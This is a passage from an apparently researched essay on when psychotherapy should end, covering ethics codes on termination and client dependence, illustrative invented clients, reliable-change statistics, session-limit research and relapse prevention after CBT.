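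Therapists seldom report ending treatment on their own initiative. In one study covered by Rabinowitz and colleagues, therapists described 66% of endings as mutual, 25% as due to outside events, 7% as the client's decision and 1% as their own. Other studies found that clients initiated about 60% or more of endings. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but therapists may also remember an ending as mutual when the client had decided on it weeks before. Even so, therapists seem rarely to tell a reluctant client that treatment must stop. Clients feel more hurt and anger after endings that the therapist initiates, which gives therapists a reason to wait for the client to raise the subject.

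### Where the two duties conflict

The duty to end therapy usually determines whether treatment should stop, while the ban on abandonment governs how it is done. Ruth's therapist can satisfy both by giving her a few weeks' notice, a trial break and a way to return. *How Does Therapy Harm?*, a synthesis of research on service users' experience, reports both abrupt, emotionally unmanageable endings and therapy that clients found difficult to escape. One study in the 2025 review classed 37% of treatments as ending too early and 23% as ending too late. Clients in both groups were less satisfied than those whose treatment ended on time.

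Now suppose Tom lives alone, sometimes thinks about suicide and says the weekly session is the only thing he gets dressed for. He isn't improving, and the nearest clinic has a nine-month waiting list. The psychologists' code has no exception for clients with nowhere else to go, so if he is not likely to benefit, his therapist must stop. Yet ending therapy with only three phone numbers and a kind letter might leave him in danger. CRPO's test avoids some of this difficulty because it requires the therapist to consider the client's condition and the available alternatives when deciding whether to stop at all.

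Tom may benefit from the sessions because they keep him safe, even though his depression hasn't lifted, and the same was probably true of Marek's monthly appointments. But this is also a convenient argument for carrying on. It would be better for the therapist to stop offering the treatment that failed and agree openly with Tom on a different role, which is to watch for danger, get him onto the waiting list and keep in touch until the new clinic takes over. The therapist should set a date to review this, or the temporary arrangement could easily last for years.

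CRPO's guidance is less helpful in Ruth's case. Its background text says that therapy should continue as long as the client is benefiting "and/or wishes to continue". Taken alone, this would let Ruth keep her Thursday sessions indefinitely, which seems to conflict with the same regulator's standard against unnecessary treatment. But the background text is an introduction, and the test in the standard that follows is whether stopping is reasonable in the circumstances. Ruth's wish to stay is a reason to give her more notice and a proper conversation, but it can hardly oblige the therapist to keep treating a problem she no longer has.

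A rule against ending therapy during a crisis can also keep treatment going indefinitely. Psychiatric Times notes that some patients resist an ending with threats of suicide, and a therapist can't safely assume that such a threat is only a tactic. If every mention of stopping brings on a crisis that postpones the ending, a harmful treatment could continue for years. The therapist should respond fully to each emergency but keep the plan to transfer the client, and bring in the next clinician while still involved.

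## When is a client's dependence on a therapist harmful?

A therapist can end treatment carefully, with notice and referrals, after the client has become less able to manage alone over two years. The duties to stop treatment and not to abandon the client would do little to prevent this, because they mainly concern the end of the relationship, and dependence grows before then. Many ethics codes therefore have a separate provision on client dependence or independence.

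### What the codes ask for

The clearest prohibition is in the Arkansas State Board of Examiners of Alcohol and Drug Abuse Counselors' *Code of Ethics* (2004). Under clause A.1.b, counsellors encourage clients' growth and "avoid fostering dependent counseling relationships". The wording appears to come from the American Counseling Association's (ACA) 1995 code. In its 2005 code, the ACA kept the first half of the sentence almost unchanged but changed the second half to "promote formation of healthy relationships".

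The new phrase, "healthy relationships", also has less force. The prohibition in the Arkansas code is a numbered clause, but the American Counseling Association put its phrase in the introduction to a section, and under its 2005 code such introductions describe what counsellors should aspire to. The 2014 code also has the phrase in an introduction. A client who had become helpless without her counsellor could still complain under the clauses on avoiding harm and ending treatment, but showing that the counsellor had encouraged her reliance would not be enough.

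The ACA doesn't seem to have explained the change. *Highlights of the 2005 ACA Code of Ethics*, an overview of selected changes by Glosoff and Kocet, two members of the taskforce that revised the code, doesn't mention it. It does report that the ACA's Governing Council had asked the taskforce to give special consideration to cultural and social justice issues. Perhaps the taskforce thought that a warning against dependence treated one culture's idea of a healthy adult as the standard for everyone, but that is a guess. Another counselling body still has the old clause, word for word, in its December 2022 code (ASACB, 2022).

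Coaches have made a similar change. The Association for Coaching and the European Mentoring and Coaching Council (EMCC) created a joint code in February 2016, and 11 professional bodies are now signatories, according to EMCC Global's notice of the latest version, *Global Code of Ethics* (2026). An early text, the Association for Coaching and EMCC's *Global Code of Ethics* (2024), lists only the two founders as signatories, so its wording probably dates from 2016. This text requires members to keep the length of a contract appropriate to the goals of the client and the sponsor (usually an employer who pays for the coaching), and to "actively work to avoid the client's dependency". The fourth version, EMCC's *Global Code of Ethics* (2025), keeps the rule on length but requires members to "actively promote the client or learner's independence, self-reliance and sense of empowerment".

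The new wording is stricter in one respect. A coach could avoid dependency just by finishing on time, but promoting independence requires active steps, such as teaching the client to plan her own week. The new wording is also weaker in one respect, because a coach could teach all this and still hint at every session that the client would slip back without the coach. The older wording forbids such hints directly. Under the new wording, a complainant would have to argue that the hints undid the teaching, so it would have been better to keep both wordings.

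Both versions apply only to coaches who belong to a signatory body. Members who break the code can lose their accreditation or membership, but the fourth version acknowledges that anyone may use the title "coach". It also says it is not exactly "a rule book".

The *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026), from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), includes a principle of respect, under which members respect clients' right to make their own decisions and "support their ability to act independently, wherever possible". BACP is the largest professional organisation for counselling and psychotherapy in the UK, and its members include coaches. It announced that the new framework becomes mandatory on 3 November 2026 and that the 2018 one applies until then.

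The two parts of that principle can conflict. Ruth's panic attacks ended months ago, but she decides to keep her weekly session. Respecting her decision means letting her stay, while supporting her ability to act independently probably means encouraging her to try a month without therapy. The framework doesn't rank one above the other, but it requires members to give reasons for their ethical decisions and to involve the client in them where possible, so Ruth's therapist couldn't just let the sessions continue by default. Ontario's regulator is more definite, since it names independence from therapy as a goal of therapy.

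### Four clients who rely on a therapist

"Dependency" is too broad a term for a rule about harm, because clients can rely on a therapist for good reasons. In the first weeks, Ruth's reliance on her Thursday sessions helped her work toward the goal she came with, and she relied on them less as she reached it. By the third month she was travelling without thinking about the session. If her therapist had refused to let her rely on the sessions in those first weeks, for fear of making her dependent, her recovery might have been slower.

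Marek's reliance on his monthly sessions hasn't faded and may never fade. His repeated relapses into severe depression justify it, but they don't justify unlimited therapy. If he asked for two sessions a week without being more ill, his therapist should ask why.

Hannah, another invented client, came to therapy after a divorce because messages from her former husband about their children upset her for days. Her therapist offered to look at her replies before she sent them. The replies improved, the quarrels stopped, and Hannah began to check every message with the therapist. A year later, she can't answer even a question about school shoes without asking the therapist first. She has stopped asking her sister for advice because the therapist's is better. Her life is calmer, and she would rate the therapist highly.

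But Hannah is now worse at the thing she wanted to learn. Before therapy she answered the messages herself, badly and with a lot of distress. Now she can't answer them at all without help, and her therapist has probably contributed to that. It helps to compare what a client can do alone now with what she could do alone at the start. Without his therapist, Marek would probably be about as vulnerable as he was before they met, while Hannah would be more helpless than before.

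This comparison isn't proof, because Hannah's former husband may have started threatening to go to court. Anyone in that position would have good reason to be more careful and to want advice. The therapist should therefore ask what else has changed before deciding that the help is the problem. It would also be useful to see how Hannah copes with an easy message while the therapist is on holiday.

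Losing her sister's advice is a separate harm, which Hannah could suffer even if she handled the messages well. A client may reach every agreed goal but let her friendships lapse, because talking to a trained listener is more comfortable than talking to friends who interrupt. When the therapist eventually leaves, retires or ends treatment, those friends may no longer be there. In its 2005 code, the American Counseling Association asks counsellors to consider enlisting relatives, friends and religious or community leaders, when appropriate and with the client's consent.

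Tom's case is harder to judge. He lives alone and gets dressed only for his weekly session. His therapist hasn't replaced anyone, because he had no one to turn to before. Relying on the therapist may be the best he can manage for now. It would become harmful if the sessions gave him just enough company that he stopped looking for it elsewhere. The therapist can guard against this by making contact with other people one of the goals, starting with a small step such as a weekly phone call to a cousin.

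### What therapists do to foster dependence

A colleague would not have objected to anything Hannah's therapist did on any single day. Each reply took a minute and spared Hannah an evening of worry. The harm came from repetition, and a therapist who judges each request separately can easily miss it.

One common way therapists encourage harmful dependence is by answering every crisis immediately. If a client who texts in distress always gets a kind reply within minutes, she never learns whether the feeling would have passed in an hour, or whether she could have calmed herself. She may also learn that distress is the surest way to get a reply. A chatbot that is available all night makes this pattern even easier to fall into. But a therapist can't solve this by ignoring messages, because some will be real emergencies, and neglecting a client in danger is a form of abandonment. The therapist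 and client can agree in advance what counts as an emergency, who responds when the therapist is away, and what the client will try before getting in touch about anything else.

Dependence can also be harmful when the therapist decides for the client. Hannah's therapist could have asked her to write a reply first and say what worried her about it, then commented on the draft. After a few weeks, the therapist could have asked to see only the difficult replies. Hannah would still have had help, but she would have done more of the work each time. But a client whose partner has threatened to kill her needs clear advice about safety that evening, without having to form her own view first.

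BACP's new framework contains a similar concern about therapists themselves. Members who use artificial intelligence must be able to show that they "have not deferred or outsourced" their decisions to it, and they remain responsible for judging its output. Presumably the worry is that therapists with a fluent adviser at hand will stop thinking cases through. Hannah, who also has such an adviser, has stopped thinking things through herself.

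Discouraging other support is the most serious of these patterns. Suppose Hannah's therapist remarks that her sister "doesn't really understand what you've been through". Hannah may then rely more on the therapist and less on her sister, who is the person most likely to ask why she still needs help with a text about shoes. Sometimes the therapist has a good reason to discourage Hannah from confiding in her sister, for instance if the sister passes everything on to the former husband. The therapist should then tell Hannah the reason, write it down and help her find someone else to confide in.

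Professional bodies disagree about how far a helper may enter a client's social life. The early Global Code required coaches to keep coaching distinct from friendship, and the fourth version still requires them to separate it from other relationships. By contrast, the ACA's 2005 revision dropped the warning against dependent relationships and let counsellors have non-romantic contact with clients outside sessions if it might benefit the client, such as attending a client's wedding.

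Rocco Cottone, the taskforce member who led that change, explained his reasons in an interview in *New Mandates and Imperatives in the Revised ACA Code of Ethics* (Glosoff, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009). His son has muscular dystrophy, he counsels people affected by the disease, and he sits beside his clients at fundraising events. He thought that if he stayed away, they would doubt that he cared about helping people with the condition.

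Cottone's case is persuasive partly because his clients already belonged to that community and would have had it without him. But if Hannah's therapist met her for coffee on Sundays because she was lonely, the therapist would be providing the company that Hannah needs to find elsewhere. The 2005 code requires counsellors to record the reason for such contact, its potential benefit and its likely consequences, beforehand if feasible. A careful counsellor would include greater reliance among those consequences.

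### The case for dependence

Some therapists would object that, for certain clients, dependence is the treatment rather than a risk to manage. Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, argued in the 1950s that some patients had missed reliable care as infants and had developed a kind of false competence in its absence. Such a patient might need to regress to a childlike dependence on the analyst before development could restart from a sounder base. A therapist who pushed this patient towards self-reliance would strengthen the false competence and leave the problem untreated.

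Winnicott was probably right that apparent competence can hide a fear of asking for help. Someone with that fear could benefit from relying on another person for a few months. But his evidence came from his own patients, and he couldn't show how they would have done in a different treatment. His theory also makes failure hard to recognise, because a therapist who expects patients to become more helpless before they improve can take almost any decline as a good sign. Rafael Osheroff's seven months at Chestnut Lodge show how long a committed team can continue while a patient gets worse. Winnicott described healthy development as a movement from dependence towards independence, though never complete independence. A therapist who follows him should therefore be able to say roughly when a patient ought to start becoming more independent and what that would look like.

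Attachment theory supports a more modest claim. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who developed it, observed that young children explore more boldly when a trusted adult is nearby, and he thought a therapist could give an adult client a similar secure base. On this view, relying on the therapist helps the client become independent, because she dares to try things alone only when she has someone to come back to. Ruth's first train trips fit this description well.

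By this argument, Hannah's dependence is a problem because a secure base is supposed to lead to exploration, and she explores less than she did a year ago. Attachment-based therapists can therefore accept a rule against fostering dependence, provided that it applies only to reliance that narrows a client's life. They could fairly object to a therapist who rations contact on principle from the first week, since a client who doubts that the therapist will be there may cling harder.

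The psychologist Robert Bornstein has argued that dependency can be healthy. A person with healthy dependency asks for help when she needs it, accepts it without shame and still makes her own decisions. He contrasts this with overdependence and with detachment, in which a person keeps others at a distance and can't ask for help. If he is right, "self-reliance" is a poor goal for the coaches' new code to set, because a detached client is already very self-reliant. Tom's independence harmed him when he was too ashamed to tell a friend that he was depressed.

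This seems correct, and it is a reason to describe the aim more carefully, as a client who can judge when she needs help and has more than one place to get it. The ACA's phrase "healthy relationships" comes closer to this than "independence" does, but a counsellor can't tell from it what to avoid.

The cultural objection is that not every society shares the ideal of an adult who decides alone. In an interview by Kaplan (2006), Courtland Lee, another member of the ACA's taskforce, described supervising a student who was giving career counselling to a Latino client. Whenever they found a promising option, the client said she would have to ask her father. This frustrated the student, who felt strongly that an adult woman was free to choose for herself. Lee explained the father's role in protecting an unmarried daughter and encouraged the student to develop a consultative relationship with the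 father.

BACP's *Ethical Framework 2026 Glossary of Terms* (2026) notes in its entry on identity that people may have an individualistic, relational or collective sense of who they are, and that this affects how they understand their autonomy and where they look for support. The glossary is not binding, but it gives British therapists reason to hesitate before concluding that a client who consults her family "can't act independently".

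The objection is strong against using independence as a general ideal, but much weaker as a defence of dependence on a therapist, because Lee's client relied on her father and not on her counsellor. If the student had persuaded her to stop asking him, she might well have asked the student instead, and a cultural misunderstanding would have produced the dependence that the old clause warned against. A rule against replacing a client's family ties is therefore consistent with respecting them.

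The objection is harder to answer when clients expect a therapist to act like a respected elder and tell them what to do. They may find a therapist who answers every question with "what do you think?" evasive or incompetent. Giving such a client direct advice does little harm if she understands the reasons well enough to use them next time and still has other people to consult. But culture doesn't justify siding with the family in every case. Lee's client may have wanted her father's blessing, or she may have been afraid of him, and the counsellor could find out only by asking her in private.

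### Asking clients whether they are dependent

Geurtzen and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure care dependency in mental health patients. It covers how far patients leave decisions to the clinician, how much they need the contact, and whether they see any alternative to it. It is sensible to keep these separate because they call for different responses. Marek might score high only on needing contact, which is no cause for alarm. Hannah would score high on leaving decisions to her therapist. A high score on lacking alternatives is ambiguous, since it could mean that a client has dropped her friends or that she lives in a small town with one therapist.

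Rozental and colleagues' Negative Effects Questionnaire includes dependence on the treatment or the therapist in its list of unwanted things that may happen during psychological treatment. Respondents say whether each one happened, how badly it affected them, and whether the treatment or something else caused it. The question about severity is valuable because Ruth, in her early weeks, could truthfully answer that she depended on her therapist and that it did her no harm.

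For the same reason, the questionnaire will miss clients who are content to be dependent. Hannah thinks her therapist has rescued her, so she would probably report either no dependence or a harmless one. Such a survey is therefore better at finding clients whose dependence troubles them than at counting everyone whose dependence does harm. It can also overcount harm, since a client who is ashamed of needing anybody may report reasonable reliance as a bad effect.

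Links between such scores and treatment results also need careful interpretation. Suppose a clinic finds that its most dependent clients are also its most depressed. Dependence may have slowed their recovery, but it is just as possible that very depressed people need more help and know it. Asking the same clients several times would show which came first, though even then a bad month could raise both scores together. Hannah's answers would be more useful if her therapist also counted how many of her former husband's messages she answered on her own each week.

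## How can a therapist tell that treatment has done its work or stopped helping?

Hannah's therapist can count the messages she answers alone, but few problems are so easy to count. Many therapists instead ask clients to fill in a short symptom questionnaire every week or two. A low score suggests that a client may no longer need treatment, while a score that stays high or climbs suggests that treatment isn't helping or is doing harm. Ethics codes require a therapist to stop on any of these grounds. But scores also change for trivial reasons, such as a bad night's sleep or a misread question, so the therapist first needs to know how large a change must be to be meaningful.

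### Has the score really changed?

The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published the usual test in 1991. It uses two facts about the questionnaire. One is its reliability, r, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how consistent its scores are, for example when the same people fill it in twice within a few days. The other is the standard deviation, s, which measures how widely scores spread in a comparison group. *suddengains*, an article about software for analysing therapy scores, sets out the formulas. The first gives the standard error of measurement, which is the typical error in a single score:

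SE = s√(1 − r)

A change is the difference between two scores, each with an error of its own, so its standard error is larger:

S_diff = √(2 × SE²) = √2 × SE

Reliable change is a change in score too large to be explained by measurement error. Jacobson and Truax set the threshold at 1.96 × S_diff. If a client hadn't changed, error alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in twenty.

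Suppose Ruth's therapist used an anxiety questionnaire with s = 6 and r = 0.85. Then SE is 6 × √0.15, or about 2.3 points, S_diff is about 3.3, and the threshold is about 6.4. Ruth scored 18 at her first session and 13 a month later. That five-point fall may have been real, but it was too small to count as reliable. By the third month her score was 9, a reliable fall of nine points from her first session.

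To count as recovered, a client must also cross a cutoff between the scores typical of people in treatment and those typical of everyone else. If the cutoff here is 10, Ruth has recovered. *The circle of security parenting and parental conflict*, a case study that applies the method, lists the other results. A client who changes reliably for the better without crossing the cutoff has improved, one who changes reliably for the worse has deteriorated, and anyone else is unchanged. Someone who goes from 12 to 9 therefore counts as unchanged, even though she crossed the cutoff, because a three-point change could easily be measurement error.

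A reliable change may not be the result of treatment, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would feel somewhat better a month later anyway. *The reliability, validity and clinical utility*, a study of a questionnaire for stroke patients, describes a reliable change as 95% likely not to be due to measurement error. That claim is too strong, because the test gives only the chance of seeing such a difference when nothing has changed. A therapist who compares thirty weekly scores with the first one also has many chances to mistake measurement error for real change, so waiting for two readings that agree is safer.

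The threshold also depends on which reliability figure the therapist uses, and researchers disagree about which is best. Some prefer a measure of how closely answers to the different questions correlate, which can give a higher r. With r = 0.92, the threshold drops to 4.7 points, so Ruth's early fall from 18 to 13 counts as reliable. The therapist should choose a figure before seeing any scores.

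Many clients never pass the test. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* reports that Hansen, Lambert and Forman looked at more than 6,000 patients in routine services and found that 56% made no reliable change and another 8% reliably got worse. Therapy may still have helped some of the 56%, because a change has to be large to count as reliable. On Ruth's questionnaire, a client who started at 11 would have to drop below 5.

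For Marek, who has stayed out of hospital for three years, "unchanged" is the result his therapist hopes for. Hannah's scores would mislead in the opposite direction, because her distress has fallen so far that she might well count as recovered, yet she can't answer a message about school shoes by herself. A score taken during therapy measures how a client is doing with the therapist's help. To know whether Hannah is ready to stop, her therapist also needs to measure her unaided functioning, or how well she manages the agreed goal when the therapist isn't available.

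### Two explanations of why progress slows

Average improvement slows as therapy goes on, and researchers have offered two explanations. One is the dose-response model, which takes its name from drug research. *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* explains that Kenneth Howard and colleagues introduced the model to psychotherapy in 1986, treating one session as one unit of medicine. In data on 2,431 clients from 15 studies, each further session helped less than the one before, and most of the improvement came by about session eight. On this view, most people respond to therapy in roughly the same way, gaining less from each further session.

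Michael Barkham and colleagues proposed the good-enough-level model in 1996. They suggested that clients improve at different speeds and stop when they have improved enough, so progress determines the length of therapy rather than the reverse. The average rate of improvement could then fall because faster clients leave, even if no client slows down. For example, if thirty clients each need to lose ten points, ten might lose two points a week and leave after five weeks, ten might lose one point a week and leave after ten, and ten might lose half a point a week and leave after twenty. The average loss among those still attending would be about 1.2 points a week for the first five weeks, 0.75 for the next five, and 0.5 after that.

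*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the good-enough level (GEL) literature* (Bone, Delgadillo and Barkham, 2021) examined 15 studies to see which model fits better. In all nine studies that looked at the speed of change, clients who had fewer sessions improved faster, as the good-enough-level model predicts. Clients with more severe symptoms at the start tended to stay longer, though the link was weak.

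The correlation between length of treatment and recovery was much less clear. Pooling five studies gave −0.24, with a margin of error so wide that the true figure could be strongly negative or moderately positive. Bone and her colleagues noticed that the result depended on which clients the studies included. Longer therapy was associated with less recovery (−0.63) in three British studies that counted only planned endings, but with more recovery (0.47) in two American studies that also included unplanned endings.

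Both results make sense. If researchers include dropouts, a client who quits after two sessions counts as a short treatment that failed, which makes longer treatment look better. If they leave dropouts out, most of the short treatments are of clients who recovered quickly, and the long ones include people like Tom, who stayed because nothing was working. Tom's therapist can't use either correlation to predict whether ten more sessions would help him.

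Bone and colleagues conclude that each model is partly right. People improve at different rates, but most who improve do so within a predictable range of sessions, usually fewer than 20 in the services reviewed.

The good-enough-level model also applies to treatment delivered by software. *Beyond Usage Time*, a 2026 article on digital therapeutics, points out that people can learn enough from a program long before finishing it, so someone who opens it less often may have recovered. She may also have given up on it, and the only way to tell is to measure how she is doing.

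### What the models imply for a session limit

Services with long waiting lists often limit everyone to the same number of sessions. If the dose-response model is right, a limit set where the curve flattens deprives each client of little benefit, and the time saved could do more good for someone still waiting. If the good-enough-level model is right, the same limit hardly affects fast improvers, who would have left anyway, but it ends therapy for slow improvers while they are still gaining as much per session as before. With a limit of ten sessions, the slowest clients in the example above would leave with only five of their ten points of improvement. That wouldn't count as a reliable change on Ruth's questionnaire, so the service might record them as people whom therapy doesn't help.

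Robinson, Delgadillo and Kellett (2019), in *The dose-response effect in routinely delivered psychological therapies*, used 26 studies of ordinary services to find the best number of sessions. They defined it as a range that starts when at least half of the clients who will respond have done so and ends when further sessions bring no more improvement. They found a range of 4 to 26 sessions, or 4 to 6 for guided self-help, in which a client works through written or online material with brief support. The 4-to-26 range is too wide to help much in setting a single limit.

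Part of the spread comes from what researchers measured. In one study in the review, half of clients recovered from acute symptoms within 5 sessions and from chronic ones within 14. Fewer than half had recovered after 52 sessions from symptoms the researchers called characterological, meaning long-standing personality problems. In another study, it took 54 sessions for half of clients to recover, but all of them had the same therapist and two-thirds had a personality disorder.

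The evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. None of the 26 studies randomly assigned clients to different lengths of treatment, and only five adjusted adequately for other differences between clients. More than half took place in university training clinics or student counselling centres. Many of the clinics already had session limits, so their data can't show what would have happened beyond those limits, and using the data to justify a limit would be circular.

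The findings are more useful as a guide to when to review progress. Robinson and colleagues recommend a formal review at session 4 of guided self-help and at session 8 of conventional therapy. If the client isn't reliably better by then, the therapist should look for obstacles, such as poor motivation, a weak relationship with the therapist or a lack of support at home, and adjust the treatment for a trial period that could run to about session 26. A client who still shows no reliable improvement probably won't respond. By this standard, Tom's therapist should have changed something around session 8, and after thirty sessions without progress, the treatment probably won't help him.

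Clients differ in how quickly they improve. In *Patient and course of care factors impacting time to response and remission*, Forand, Nettiksimmons and colleagues (2026) followed 7,161 adults who received therapy for depression by video or phone. About 68% responded at some point, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half. Of those who responded, half first did so by session 6, 82% by session 12 and 96% by session 24.

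The 96% figure is a weaker argument for stopping at session 24 than it seems, because it doesn't show how often clients who haven't responded by then respond later. In the study, 778 people were still in treatment without a response after session 24, and roughly 190 of them, or about one in four, eventually responded. Some of these late responses were probably brief, since only 66% of everyone who ever responded still met the standard at their last recorded session.

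Forand and colleagues also tried to predict who would respond late. Health, diagnosis and severity at the start made a large difference to a client's chance of responding early. In the model, someone with mild anxiety, good health and a single diagnosis had an 81% chance of responding within 12 sessions, against 47% for someone with severe symptoms, chronic pain and several diagnoses. After session 24, these factors no longer helped predict who would respond. Clients did better from then on if their scores had already fallen somewhat or had varied a good deal from week to week. A client like Tom, whose score has stayed high and flat, is a strong candidate for a different treatment.

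The team argue that simple session limits are probably inadequate. Some of them work for Two Chairs, a therapy company that would lose income under strict limits, but their figures support the argument. A planned review at session 12 or 24, with permission to continue if there is some sign of progress, would save many of the same hours as a limit and do less harm to clients who improve slowly. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a guideline on depression, gives 12 to 16 sessions as the best dose for most patients but describes the relationship between sessions attended and improvement as unclear. It is reasonable to tell Tom at his first appointment to expect 12 to 16 sessions, provided nobody treats that range as a quota.

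### How well therapists foresee failure

Even an experienced therapist may need a questionnaire to notice that a client is getting worse. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan and colleagues (2005) found that therapists rarely predicted correctly who would fail to benefit. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, a study of a similar monitoring tool, reports that the therapists in Hannan's study expected 3 of 550 clients to end treatment worse off, while 40 did.

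A therapist who predicted that none of these clients would deteriorate would have been right about 93% of them. Therapists can therefore be right about most clients, and trust their judgment, while failing to identify nearly all of those who get worse. Few therapists expect to harm the person they are about to see, and one who did could hardly continue with any conviction.

Noticing the decline as it happens is also difficult. In a survey reported in *Do we know when our clients get worse* (2009), therapists most often named worsening symptoms as the sign that a client was deteriorating, but the article warns that clinicians may have trouble detecting this. A client who likes her therapist may say she is fine, and one who has always been low shows no obvious sign when her mood drops a little further.

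Hannan and colleagues compared the therapists with a simple set of rules that checked clients' questionnaire scores against the progress expected of someone with the same starting point. The rules identified every client who had deteriorated by the end of treatment, and 85% of them by the third session. A procedure that flagged everybody would also catch every deterioration, so the value of the rules depends on how many false alarms they raise. If they caught 34 of the 40 clients who got worse but also flagged one in ten of the other 510, 51 of their 85 warnings would be false. Such a warning would give a therapist good reason to ask the client what is going wrong, but little reason to end treatment.

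Therapists may also continue treatment after seeing that it isn't working. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* lists possible reasons, including the client's fear of getting worse, the support the client feels, and the therapist's reluctance to disappoint the client or to admit that treatment has brought too little change. A questionnaire can't remove any of these reasons, but it can make the lack of progress harder to overlook, particularly if the client sees the scores too.

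### Giving therapists the scores

Several monitoring systems now routinely give therapists this information. The client fills in a questionnaire before the session, and the software shows the therapist the trend and warns if the client has fallen behind the expected path. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems*, Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022) justify such warnings by noting that about 5–10% of participants in clinical trials of therapy end up worse than they began, and that even more show no discernible effect.

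Early results were promising. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* reports that Michael Lambert and Kenichi Shimokawa pooled nine randomised trials of two such feedback systems and concluded that feedback could halve the number of clients who deteriorate. Most of the benefit came from spotting early which clients were not progressing as expected.

A later and larger meta-analysis found a more modest benefit, which *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy*, a pilot study from Argentina, reports as a small effect on symptoms and 20% less dropout. If about 20% of clients usually leave early and without success, as Swift and Greenberg estimated, feedback would bring this down to about 16%. That is worth a few minutes before each session. But the meta-analysis included some uncontrolled studies, and clinics that choose to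 monitor their results may be better run in other ways.

Lower dropout does not mean that treatment ends at the right time, however, because a therapist who uses the scores only to keep clients from leaving could prolong treatment for people like Ruth, who no longer need it. The software should therefore also alert the therapist when a client has stayed below the cutoff for some weeks, so that the two can discuss whether to stop.

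Scores become less trustworthy once they are used to decide who may stay in therapy. If Ruth knew that three scores below 10 would mean losing her Thursday session, she might start focusing on her worst moments when she filled in the form. She could do this without lying, because how often she felt nervous is partly a matter of judgment. Her therapist can reduce the temptation by treating a low score as a reason to discuss whether to stop, and by asking about things that are easier to check, such as how many train journeys she made last week.

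### Teaching clients to manage alone

A good score at the last session doesn't show whether the client will stay well without the therapist. Cognitive therapists are unusually explicit about preparing clients to manage on their own. Cognitive therapy, the best-known form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), teaches clients to examine the thoughts that accompany their distress and test them in practice. It aims to teach this method well enough that clients can treat themselves.

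Ruth, for instance, was sure she would faint if she panicked on a train. At first her therapist helped her write down this prediction, plan a two-stop journey and record what happened. Some weeks later she was choosing the journeys and writing the predictions on her own, and the therapist mostly asked what she had learned. Practice between sessions is essential because Ruth has to use the method on a train, not in the therapist's office. Hannah's therapist, by contrast, kept improving the replies without teaching her how to improve them herself.

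Towards the end of treatment, the therapist spaces out the sessions, perhaps from weekly to fortnightly and then monthly. The client has to cope alone for longer between sessions but can still bring any difficulty to the next appointment. The longer gaps also give the therapist some evidence of how well the client copes without help, which weekly sessions don't provide.

There is some evidence against infrequent sessions, but it comes from people who are still trying to get better. One study that Robinson and colleagues reviewed found that clients improved sooner with weekly than with fortnightly sessions, and the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* finds little support for treatment less than once a week. These findings are a reason not to space out Tom's sessions in the hope of making him more independent, but they don't count against doing so for Ruth.

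The last part of treatment is a plan for relapse, the return of the problem after recovery. Ruth's could be one page listing her early warning signs (such as standing near the doors or finding reasons to drive), the exercises that helped before, and the point at which she should ring the therapist. It should also say that a single panic attack on a bad day isn't a relapse, because a client who mistakes it for one may conclude that she was never well.

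Some therapists also offer booster sessions some weeks after treatment ends. In a Canadian trial with 434 participants, adding three boosters to an online CBT course for depression and anxiety improved symptoms and daily functioning (Juul, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2023, *The difference between shorter- versus longer-term psychotherapy for adult mental health disorders*). That result supports a few spaced sessions after a short course, but it doesn't show that they are better than the same number of sessions added earlier.

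### Whether the gains last

The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* report that the benefits of CBT for anxiety last for six to twelve months after treatment in many studies, and for five years in some. These benefits also seem to last longer than those of medication do after patients stop taking it. Ruth's months without an attack are what one would expect after successful CBT, so caution alone is not a good enough reason for her therapist to keep seeing her every week.

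Depression returns more often, so it is a harder test. Dimidjian and colleagues randomly assigned 241 people with major depression to the antidepressant paroxetine, cognitive therapy, behavioural activation (in which clients plan and carry out rewarding activities) or a placebo. The active treatments lasted 16 weeks. Both psychotherapy groups then stopped treatment, while patients on paroxetine either continued for a year or switched to a placebo, without knowing which. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that 55–65% of recovered patients who had stopped therapy or kept taking the drug stayed well over the year, compared with 40% of those switched to a placebo.

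In a trial of similar design that Steven Hollon and colleagues published in 2005, patients who had finished cognitive therapy also relapsed less than those who stopped medication and no more than those who stayed on it. Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about CBT for depression in a 2013 meta-analysis.

Even with random assignment, these comparisons may be biased, because only patients who recovered entered the follow-up, and those who recover in cognitive therapy may differ from those who recover on a drug. Perhaps the therapy patients were already better at solving problems and would have stayed well after any treatment. Stopping an antidepressant can also cause withdrawal symptoms that resemble a relapse, which would make therapy look better. Still, people who had stopped therapy did about as well as people still in treatment, which would be unlikely if therapy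 helped clients only while it continued.

Longer studies also found less relapse after CBT. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention*, a meta-analysis, includes three trials that followed patients for more than two years. In two of them, both run by Giovanni Fava and colleagues, patients who had CBT relapsed over six years at about 36% of the comparison group's rate. The third, by Bockting and colleagues, lasted five and a half years and found a smaller reduction, to 71% of the comparison rate. Most of that benefit was in patients with at least four earlier episodes, who relapsed at 46% of the comparison rate. For patients with fewer episodes, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

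Marek has had four episodes, so he belongs to the group that gained most. These trials suggest that a course of CBT aimed at preventing relapse might protect him for years after it ends. If his monthly sessions offer only support and teach him nothing he could use on his own, his therapist should consider offering him such a course.

### When stopping may be a mistake

Relapse rates are also a reason for caution about ending therapy. If 55–65% of recovered patients stay well for a year afterward, 35–45% don't. Some people with recurrent depression therefore go on to maintenance therapy, which is less intensive and continues after recovery to prevent another episode.

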